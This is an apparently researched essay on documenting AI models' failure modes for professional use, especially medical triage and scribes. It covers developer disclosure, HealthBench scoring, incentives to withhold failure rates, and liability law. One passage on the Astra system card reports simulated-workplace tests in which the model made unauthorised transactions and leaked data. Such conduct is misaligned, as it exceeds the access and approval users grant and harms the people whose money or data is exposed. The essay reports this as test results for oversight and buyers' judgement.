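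The problem persists in more recent models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* covers six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and reports an overall accuracy of 89.11%. But half of the 50 cases were emergencies, which the models generally recognised. The models more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home, so accuracy would probably be lower in a clinic that sees few emergencies.

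As with the AI scribes, published rates depend on what the researchers count as an error. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. The lowest rate came from a study that may have defined under-triage more narrowly, based on harm.

### How updates make a profile expire

A developer can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product. Unless the developer tells its customers, they may not notice that a profile they rely on describes an older model. Even announced changes can come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users of ChatGPT in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses its automated monitors flagged for at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months,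 though OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate.

Only OpenAI could have produced that figure, because it alone can monitor billions of health messages a week. The figure doesn't show whether people understood the answers or acted on them. It also doesn't distinguish an invented drug interaction from a wrong date, so a doctor couldn't use it to decide what to check.

ChatGPT Health itself changed even more. OpenAI had opened it to a limited group of users, and more than 70% of their health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. On 23 July, five months after Ramaswamy and colleagues published their test, OpenAI introduced a new version that lets people use their health records in any conversation (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Paying users could choose a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the new version, so the 52% applies to a product OpenAI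 no longer offers in the same form.

An update can also fix one failure and make another worse. *Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* reports that newer versions of ChatGPT gave better answers about children's growth but recommended seeing a professional much less often. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, from 2023, shows the same thing on a small scale. Unsafe triage fell from 15 of 37 emergency patients with ChatGPT 3.5 to 8 of 37 with ChatGPT 4.0, but the newer version gave unsafe advice to one patient whom the older one had triaged correctly.

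When a new model replaces an old one, nurses who have learned to watch for the old model's errors may overlook the new model's. Suppose a hospital keeps 300 test cases and the old model gets 12 wrong. If the new model also gets 12 wrong, the error rate is still 4%, but all 12 could be different cases. The hospital could not tell from the overall rate that its advice to nurses was out of date.

Comparisons between models are just as hard to generalize. *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models* put Grok 3 in the better of two groups for questions about perforated ulcers, and ChatGPT and Gemini in the worse one. In the test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 did best, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash and then Grok 4.1. The versions, the subject and the scoring all differed, so these results don't show which difference reversed the order. For a buyer, a ranking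 from one specialty and one version is weak evidence about other specialties or versions.

A profile therefore needs to name the exact model version and product settings tested. The developer is best placed to repeat tests of the model, because it knows when an update is coming and can run them before release. The vendor has to retest when it changes a filter or an instruction. A deployer can rerun its own stored cases as part of local validation, but only if somebody tells it about the change or it tests on a regular schedule.

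### Dividing the failures between developer and deployer

Developers can profile failures, such as invented sources, that they can spot in the output without knowing who asked. They can also test the same questions in 40 languages and report where the answers get worse, or measure how often a model misses an emergency when given a full description of it. Vendors would still need to test for these failures again in their own products, but they could use the developers' results to decide where to start.

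Over-reliance by staff, at the other extreme, depends on workload, training and habit, so a developer can warn about it but can't measure it for a hospital it has never seen. The same goes for whether patients follow the advice. In one study covered by the review of primary-care tools, 53% of the patients the tool triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have received care elsewhere or not needed it. A hospital could investigate this with its own records, which a developer doesn't have.

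The disputed failures arise between the model and its user, such as when people forget to mention symptoms or ignore the right diagnosis. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models in conversations where the patient's answers are written in advance, so that the model could ask about a fever or a blood sugar reading before giving advice. A developer could repeat such a test cheaply after each update. But it wouldn't show which questions real people misunderstand or which advice they disregard. To find that out, Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before release.

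Researchers could test how well a developer's profile predicts these failures by running the same cases through one fixed version of a model in three settings: the model alone, two products built on it, and those products used by staff at several hospitals. They would randomly assign staff to products and cases. Before the last stage, they would predict the errors at each hospital from the developer's error rates for each type of case, weighted by the hospital's mix of patients. If the predictions for a failure mode were close at most of the hospitals, the developer could profile it for everyone. If they were accurate for the products alone but not once staff used them, each hospital would have to measure that failure itself.

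If researchers in the hospital stage waited for errors to happen, they would need about 1,660 cases per hospital to distinguish an uncaught error rate of 2% from one of 3.6%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting known errors in simulated cases and counting how many the staff catch would take much less work. About 20 planted errors per hospital would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 10%, although researchers would need to spread them over more staff, and probably use more of them, so that one unusually careful nurse didn't decide the result. They would also have to keep planted errors rare, because nurses who met one in every third case would soon start checking more carefully than usual.

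## What developers publish now

Recent audits of model cards and system cards indicate how much developers tell the public about their tests. None of the audits looked for failure profiles, so they are only indirect evidence. A more direct check is possible in health, because OpenAI now publishes medical test results when it releases major models.

### How much detail developers give

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers had released with their models, along with 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. A report got 0 for omitting a topic, 1 for a vague mention such as "Our model can exhibit X", 2 for a concrete result with little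 explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it in context. OpenAI's warning that Whisper may add text nobody spoke would probably get a 1, because it gives no rate.

Developers' own reporting averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations 2.62. The 2026 version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers 248 third-party sources, reaches the same conclusion. Part of the gap is probably due to the method. The team found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was almost certain to contain details about bias, while a developer that skipped the topic scored 0. But few developers reached 3 on any topic, and that result doesn't depend on the comparison with outside studies.

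Some developers also disclose less than they used to. Meta scored 3 on bias for Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023, but 1 for Llama 4 in 2025. The trend across all developers is less clear, since the average rose from 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 for those released in the next. One developer told Reuel and colleagues in a September 2025 interview that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics", or are required by regulation.

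The study deliberately left out models adapted for particular uses, and the products that companies build on models. A developer that published excellent figures on invented court cases would have received no credit for doing so.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

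The fall from 58 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

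On risks, Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish test results but say too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters for a hospital because a model trained on a medical exam may score well by reproducing the answers. Companies also disclosed less about how people use their models, and with what effects, than about most other topics. Without that information, a hospital can't judge whether a developer's test cases resemble the questions nurses ask.

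Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, but the difference was greatest on the data, labour and computing that went into the model. A company can be very open about these and still publish no error rate for medicine or law.

### Warnings that name no failures

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can run. As of 11 January 2026, 498 of the 500 had a model card, and 376 had safety-specific fields. The team also searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. The most common subjects were information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183).

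A keyword count doesn't show whether a card is useful. When Chae and colleagues read the safety sections, they found that developers often relied on general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". These sections didn't describe how the model was tested, which failures the testers observed or what made those failures more likely. Such a disclaimer gives a lawyer or doctor no more information than the usual notice that a model may make mistakes.

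Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a model card contained. So a clinic can't assume that a popular model's many users have pushed its developer to describe its faults.

Developers also rarely disclosed, in any standard form, whether they had trained a model on another model's output. Buyers of speech recognisers, for example, would want to know this because some newer ones were trained on Whisper's transcripts and could have picked up its tendency to invent sentences.

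The sample excludes closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which many professionals use. It also counts models rather than companies. Alibaba's Qwen family makes up 19.2% of the 500, so one company's habits have a large effect on the totals.

Language models could make cards easier to write, but they can't supply missing test results. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three small models each drafted cards from research papers and other project documents. Their drafts agreed closely on fields such as ethical considerations, mostly because the documents contained little on those topics.

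### Who runs the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 system cards for leading models to the organisations that ran and funded them. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards. In some cases a developer had funded an organisation that helped evaluate its models.

Whether a test is internal or external does not determine whether it is sound or useful to a hospital. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the outside evaluators as a few specialised private groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. Many of the private groups focus on particular risks. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute from their scores because the reports mostly covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.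 The 32% of evaluations that came from outside therefore probably contain little about wrong doses or invented cases.

The 75 cards also include only the tests that developers chose to cite. A university study that found a model misses emergencies, for example, would not be counted unless a developer mentioned it. The 68% figure doesn't show whether the test results were good or bad, or whether any of the tests concerned professional work.

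### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench is a medical test that OpenAI created and released in 2025. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes 5,000 realistic scenarios in 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each scenario has a rubric that lists what a good answer should or shouldn't do, with points for each item. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and instruction following.

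OpenAI uses its model GPT-4.1 to grade whether an answer meets each criterion. It found that the model's grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched each other. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the points it could have earned, and the test score is the average over all the answers.

That average can conceal a serious mistake. In this invented example, a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever:

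| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a doctor must see the baby urgently | 10 | No | Yes |
| Asks about feeding and breathing | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take the temperature properly | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **20** | **50%** | **50%** |

An answer that misses an emergency can get the same score as one that is curt. If a developer publishes only the average score, a hospital can't tell whether the model lost points for missing emergencies or for being curt. Publishing the results for each criterion would reveal the difference.

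Long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so OpenAI adjusts for length:

adjusted score = original score − *k* × (*L* − 2,000) ÷ 500

Here *L* is the length of the answer in characters, and *k* is a penalty that varies by test version. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. For HealthBench Professional, a newer test of the tasks clinicians use models for, *k* is 1.47. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, so its length-adjusted score is 68.2 − 1.47 × 2.37, or about 64.7.

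### Health results in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on four versions of the test. HealthBench Hard uses the more difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed were important. The table gives the adjusted scores out of 100, with the original scores in brackets.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
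|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

Astra's substantial improvement on HealthBench Professional doesn't depend on the adjustment for answer length. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Astra until OpenAI made that adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable because a doctor may have no use for a longer answer, and OpenAI published both sets of figures so that readers could see its effect.

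The Consensus score looks most like an error rate, and it has hardly changed from one model to the next. The 4.5% of points Astra missed isn't necessarily the share of its answers that fail, because the missing points could be spread over many answers or concentrated in a few, and some may be the grader's mistakes. OpenAI believes the best models are nearing a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, above which scores no longer measure real improvement. OpenAI doesn't report in the card which criteria Astra still fails to meet.

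OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September, 19 days after it released the card, because it had configured the test incorrectly. It recorded the correction with a date in the change log, as any publisher of test results should, but left out the earlier figures, so readers who didn't save them can't tell how much the mistake mattered.

OpenAI also tests its models on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, with identifying details removed. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did both less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it selected conversations in which models are prone to error. The sample also misses errors that no user noticed, which may be the most dangerous ones for a professional. Neither measure is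 specific to medicine.

For mental health, OpenAI simulates long conversations with difficult users and reports the share of the model's replies that comply with the company's safety policies. A reply could comply with these policies and still be poor clinical advice. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6.1 Terra in October, includes a section on this test.

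All of this takes up a small part of the Astra card. In the version OpenAI first published, health and factual errors occupy pages 17 to 20. The next 50 pages or so cover whether the model follows restrictions, deceives people or evades monitoring.

Anthropic's documents have a different emphasis. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with the model's gains in coding, long office tasks, mathematics and science. Another Anthropic system card has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. These sections cover the safety of people in distress who talk to Claude, but a doctor who wants help with a discharge summary needs different information.

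Few developers' results are available for direct comparison. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard listed only three models in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, and scores ranged from 55.7 to 60.5, the same range as in OpenAI's own table for the three GPT-5.6 models. Even if Anthropic and Google published scores on the same questions, a hospital would have to check that they had used the same grader and length adjustment.

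### Documents organised by use

Some companies write a document for each service or field instead of each major release. Microsoft's transparency notes and Amazon's AI service cards both set out a service's intended uses and limitations. In a separate card for MedGemma, its open model for medical text and images, Google reports results by medical task and tells developers to validate the model for their own purpose. In the original version, Google also warned that it hadn't evaluated MedGemma for multi-turn conversations, a warning that a company planning a chatbot for patients could act on.

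This arrangement lets a buyer look up a service without reading a long report on a model. It also encourages the writer to consider particular uses. But a list of limitations for a general service may be no more specific than the one in a model card, and MedGemma's card can't cover the products that other companies build with it.

The mental health tests by Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, come closer to showing which cases go wrong. In August 2026, Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly when suicide comes up in creative writing or roleplay. A school counsellor could use that finding to decide what to ask a student about.

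OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information on how people use their chatbots for support, which made its simulated users more realistic. They and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that most outsiders test. Developers that don't want to write about a field themselves could help others in the same way.

### How far this is from a failure profile

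The table takes the parts of the invented scribe profile and compares them with what the Astra card offers on health.

| Part of a failure profile | What the Astra card gives |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Overall HealthBench scores, without the kinds of mistakes behind them; breaches of policy in mental health conversations |
| Frequency | Average scores out of 100, and shares of replies that comply with policy |
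| Conditions | Separate results for clinicians' tasks, difficult conversations, mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not for each specialty |
| Severity | Included in the rubric points, but not reported separately |
| How to catch it | Nothing |

A hospital could therefore learn from the card that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at clinicians' tasks, but not for which patients it is likely to be wrong or how often. A hospital with software engineers could find out more by running HealthBench itself, because OpenAI published the questions and rubrics. The Inspect Evals version lets outsiders run it with a standard set of testing tools, and the staff could then read the answers that lost the most points. But many hospitals, especially independent ones, already struggle to test the simpler models they have.

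OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing some unflattering results, such as a score of 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. Its most candid breakdown of failures covers office work. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and counted the unintended results by type. Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8% without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, and 4.3% with those instructions, which are the default for users. It leaked data at a rate of 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them.

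OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often Astra will do such things in a real office. A manager can still see from them that the instructions reduced unauthorised purchases but not data leaks, and can restrict the model's access to sensitive files. A medical version could list missed emergencies, wrong doses and invented findings, with rates for each specialty.

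OpenAI has much of the material for such a table. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that doctors working with the company review its models' answers and identify failure modes. OpenAI says HealthBench's rubrics also cover whether an answer sends patients to medical care when it should. The company could count how often each model fails those criteria and publish the counts next to the average.

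## Why companies hold back from publishing failures

A developer that has counted the emergencies its model misses may have good reason to publish the number even if no law requires it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed sellers that know the quality of their product, can prove it to buyers and can't lie about it. Buyers who see no proof will suspect that such a seller has something to hide, which gives the seller a reason to disclose.

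In an invented example, three vendors sell AI scribes that make a serious error in 2%, 8% and 20% of notes. Buyers know the three rates but not which vendor has which.

1. At first nobody publishes, so buyers expect the average from every vendor: (2 + 8 + 20) ÷ 3 = 10%. The vendor with 2% publishes, because buyers think its product is five times worse than it is.
2. Buyers now know that the two silent vendors have rates of 8% and 20%, so they expect 14% from each. The vendor with 8% publishes too. (It would already have gained a little when buyers expected 10%.)
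3. Only the vendor with 20% is left, and buyers can work out its rate from its silence. It gains nothing by withholding the figure.

Economists call this process unravelling. It works for any number of vendors, because buyers always underrate the best of the silent ones.

Business-focused companies score high on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives the theory some support, since business buyers probably ask more questions. But the legal research vendors that withdrew from Vals's comparison evidently didn't expect law firms to assume the worst about them.

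### When silence pays

Unravelling depends on buyers noticing what a vendor has left out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

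Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, so they guessed too high unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so those who withheld their numbers were mostly right to expect to benefit.

A hospital rarely gets that kind of feedback. It may buy a scribe only once every few years, and it won't learn a silent vendor's error rate unless it tests the product. Its purchasing staff are probably more careful than participants in a laboratory experiment, but even a minority of inattentive buyers gives a vendor reason to stay silent. If 40% of buyers still expect a 10% error rate from the worst vendor and the rest correctly infer 20%, the average expectation is 16%, so the vendor benefits from silence because buyers on average underestimate its error rate.

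Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the fattiest ones didn't. When those had to carry labels, their market share fell, which suggests that many shoppers hadn't inferred the fat content from the missing label.

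Silence is also ambiguous when a vendor may never have tested its product, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are 30 vendors, ten each with error rates of 2%, 8% and 20%, and half of each group have tested. The tested vendors with 2% and 8% publish their rates, while the five with 20% stay silent, as do the 15 that haven't tested. Buyers who reason perfectly would expect an error rate of (15 × 10% + 5 × 20%) ÷ 20 = 12.5% from a silent vendor, so the vendors with 20% look much better than they are. If 27 of the 30 had tested, buyers would expect 17.5% from a silent vendor, and the worst vendors would gain less by staying silent.

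In this example, a vendor would benefit from testing in secret because it could publish a good result and withhold a bad one. One developer told Reuel and colleagues something similar.

Published figures can also mislead buyers if vendors count errors in different units. If each note has 20 sentences and errors are independent, the worst vendor, with errors in about 20% of its notes, could advertise an error rate of about 1.1% of sentences, which would look better than the best vendor's 2% of notes.

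Finally, publishing may have costs, including clinicians' time for testing and sales lost when a rival quotes the vendor's figures. Suppose these costs hurt a vendor as much as buyers overestimating its error rate by seven percentage points. The vendor with a 2% error rate still publishes. The vendor with 8% doesn't, because publishing would lower buyers' estimate by only six points, from 14%, so buyers can't tell it apart from the vendor with 20%. Lawsuits are harder to predict, and they can make publishing either more or less attractive.

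### Evidence of knowledge, or a missing warning

Under American law, a company can be liable for failing to warn if its product carried a foreseeable risk, the company gave no reasonable warning, and a warning would have prevented the harm. The details vary by state, and courts are still working out when AI software counts as a product. Publishing a failure gives a company an answer to the claim that it didn't warn anyone, but it also gives an injured person evidence that the company knew about the problem.

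Florida uses both arguments in its suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers and that its advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. To show that OpenAI knew of a danger, the state quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that unsafe prompts could lead the model to give "advice on committing crimes". OpenAI had disclosed the danger in that report, but few ChatGPT users are likely to have read it.

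Florida also cites outside research loosely, so a developer that publishes a carefully qualified failure rate can expect opposing lawyers to drop the qualifications. The state cites Bean and colleagues as showing that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves, but many of the failures in that experiment arose in the exchange between the person and the model. It also cites the broadcasters' finding that 45% of answers about the news had problems, but that figure covers four assistants, and ChatGPT's rate was 37% or lower.

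The company's position in court depends on whether it tested and what it did with the result:

| What the company did | What an injured person can argue | What the company can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and published | It knew about the failure and sold the product anyway | It warned the people who could catch the failure |
| Tested and kept the result private | It knew and warned nobody | Very little, if the result comes out during the lawsuit |
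| Never tested | A careful company would have found the failure | It didn't know and couldn't reasonably have known |

Keeping a bad result private may be a company's cheapest choice, even though it is the hardest to defend. Suppose publishing would cost the company $5 million in sales, and keeping the result private carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs $50 million. The expected cost of secrecy is $1 million. With these invented figures, a company that cared only about money would publish only if the chance of a lawsuit exceeded 10%.

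Companies also take a legal risk by not testing. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. An AI vendor that never checked its scribe for wrong doses might therefore lose a case even if its files contained no damaging test result. But the injured person would have to show what a reasonable test would have found, which is much harder than producing the company's own report.

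### Warning the professional

A rule from drug law could make publishing more attractive. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts apply to prescription medicines and many medical devices, a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of each patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for that patient.

If courts extended this doctrine to AI scribes, a vendor could protect itself by telling doctors that the product sometimes adds a physical examination to the notes of phone consultations. A notice that AI "may make mistakes" probably wouldn't be adequate, so the vendor would have a legal reason to be specific. The immunity in the RISE Act would give vendors much more protection.

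The doctrine fits a scribe imperfectly, because a doctor prescribes a drug for a particular patient, while a hospital usually chooses the scribe for everyone. The doctrine also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the warning. If a doctor admits to never reading the vendor's documents, a patient may lose the claim that the warning was inadequate, because a better warning wouldn't have changed what the doctor did.

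It also offers no obvious protection when a patient consults a chatbot directly. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous" a few hours before a medical emergency. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* says this may be the first case to test whether product liability law covers how a company designs and deploys a generative AI chatbot. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, OpenAI replied that under its terms people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care.

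A general ban on diagnosis is a weak warning if the company also promotes the product for health questions, as Florida alleges OpenAI does. The ban also doesn't describe how the model fails. Someone with a worrying symptom would have learned more from a statement that the model sometimes mistakes an emergency for a chronic complaint.

### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes the company's knowledge much less important. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless or knew about the defect. A published failure rate could still help prove the defect.

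The directive also gives companies less reason to avoid testing. A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. The company's own ignorance isn't enough, so a vendor that never checked whether its AI scribe invents doses can't use this defence if outside researchers could have found the problem.

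Secrecy also becomes riskier. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

However, a warning offers less protection under the directive than under the American doctrine. Courts must consider a product's instructions and warnings when deciding whether it was defective, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A European vendor therefore can't expect to avoid liability just by publishing a list of failures.

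The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a vendor that builds a model released this way into a product it sells is responsible for the model's defects. The vendor therefore has a reason to test the model, even if the developer has little reason to publish anything.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of private property and data. A patient injured by a wrong dose could claim under it, but a client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented precedent couldn't, nor could a person wrongly refused a loan. The client and the loan applicant depend on contracts and national law, so the directive does little to encourage failure profiles in law and banking.

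### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

American states can also act against companies that exaggerate the quality of their products. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts clinical summaries and notes. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 (also 0.001%). In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

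A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is extremely difficult to prove. If the rate was per summary, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident in it. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces did have enough summaries to check, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries.

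Pieces settled without a fine. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the company's advertising must now define any such metric clearly. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Although the case concerned one advertised number, the settlement also requires Pieces to tell customers about its products' known limitations and harmful uses.

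Pieces denies wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the agreement would last at most five years. No court ruled on the figures, but the California Department of Justice later cited the settlement as an example of a developer "making false claims about its products", which treats the allegation as proven.

Another vendor could wrongly conclude from the Texas settlement that it is safer not to publish an error rate, because the state would then have no figure to investigate. The settlement's terms are reasonable, since a hospital can't use a hallucination rate without knowing what the vendor counted. But a cautious lawyer may find it easier to remove the rate from a brochure than to define it and defend the method.

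### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Florida's suit was the first of several. Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately, and allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. Texas sued on 23 October, and California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

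These are allegations, and most concern children, suicide or violence rather than professional work. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT already had protections for children and that it would keep improving them. In response to Texas, OpenAI said that it worked with experts to reduce risks and wanted policies that applied to the whole industry.

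Florida's complaint is the most relevant to professionals. It contrasts OpenAI's advertising, including Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", with examples of invented court cases and bad tax advice. It describes fines of $10,000 for a lawyer in California, $5,000 for one in New York and $1,000 for one in Florida after ChatGPT invented cases. The lawyers paid those fines, but Florida now argues that OpenAI had encouraged people to trust the product.

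The financial risk could be large. Florida seeks penalties under a law that allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a company that doesn't test its models could still be penalised. Texas is also seeking up to $10,000 per violation and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

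If the states win, companies will have to keep their advertising consistent with their test results. A developer could do that by publishing its failures where customers will see them, or by toning down its advertisements and publishing nothing new. A marketing department that wants to keep its slogans may well oppose a failure profile, because any contrast between the slogans and the profile would help future plaintiffs.

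### Contracts that forbid customers to publish tests

Customers could publish the figures that a vendor keeps private, but their contracts may forbid it. Such terms are common in the database industry, where they are called "DeWitt clauses" after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he helped publish a comparison of database systems in which Oracle did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to bar customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied the term.

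Vendors have a reasonable argument for some control over the test results their customers publish. A customer may configure a product badly or test an old version, and one that sells a competing product may design the test to favour its own. But a veto over publication biases the published results in the same way as the right to withdraw from Vals's comparison does.

Some companies are less restrictive. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, dropped its ban on customers publishing benchmarks in 2021. Several cloud providers have allowed publication if the customer gives enough detail for others to repeat the test and lets the provider test the customer's products in return. The first condition is sensible, but the second mainly suits technology companies, since a hospital has no rival software for the provider to test.

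Contract terms vary between AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but this restriction doesn't prevent a hospital from publishing an error rate. The terms for specialised products are harder to check because vendors often negotiate contracts privately, and a confidentiality clause may cover test results without mentioning benchmarks. A law firm that found invented cases in its research tool might need a lawyer's opinion before it could warn other firms.

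The law protects some reviewers. In 2003 a New York court stopped the company behind McAfee antivirus software from using a clause that restricted reviews and benchmarks, because the wording could make customers think the law itself forbade publication. That reasoning doesn't invalidate a clearly worded ban. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 invalidates standard terms that stop individuals from reviewing products, but it doesn't cover a hospital's negotiated contract.

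Health-record software is an exception. A federal rule issued in 2020 barred the makers of certified systems from restricting most of what customers say about usability, security and their own experience. A records company that adds a scribe to its certified system therefore has much less power to silence a hospital than an independent scribe vendor that isn't certified, even though the hospital needs the same freedom to speak about both products.

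### Changing the incentives

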